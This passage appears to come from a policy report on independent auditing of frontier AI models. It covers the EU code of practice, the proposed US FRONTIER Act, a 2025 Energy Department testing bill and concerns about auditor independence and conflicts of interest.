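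Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The second exception matters for now because there are so few qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires these developers to assess systemic risks whether or not they sign.

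The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require each very large developer to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". A summary from Trahan's office (2026) says a federal official would license and oversee these organisations. They would have access to unredacted material and would assess whether the developer's safety framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Each violation of the act could cost up to $1 million per day.

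The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says a separate auditor would also certify that the developer was following its own framework. This division makes sense because a company can fully comply with an inadequate framework. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Rubio-Licht cites a report that OpenAI supports the bill.

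An older proposal, a 2025 bill described by Biometric Update, would give the government a more direct role. It would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing an advanced model, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules. Third Way thinks licensed private organisations or CAISI could do compulsory vetting, but that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic assessments.

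If audits were compulsory, developers could less easily cite secrecy as a reason to refuse them and would have to argue about the terms instead. But compulsory audits wouldn't ensure that auditors were independent. The FRONTIER Act would have developers hire their own verifiers from a licensed group. Auditors in Gujarat also needed the regulator's approval, but that didn't make them honest while the factories they audited chose and paid them.

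The White House accord leaves auditors' independence even less certain. Desai, whose company would gain from a demand for accredited assessors, complains that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then judge whether they work. The gap is real despite her commercial interest, but accreditation isn't the only way to fill it. A rule against auditing one's own work would impose little burden and wouldn't exclude nonprofits such as METR.

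An industry body could make the decision instead, but the Council on Foreign Relations warns that proposals modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers, raise immediate concerns about conflicts of interest. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She also wants agreed standards of measurement, a way to tell other affected parties about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems testers find.
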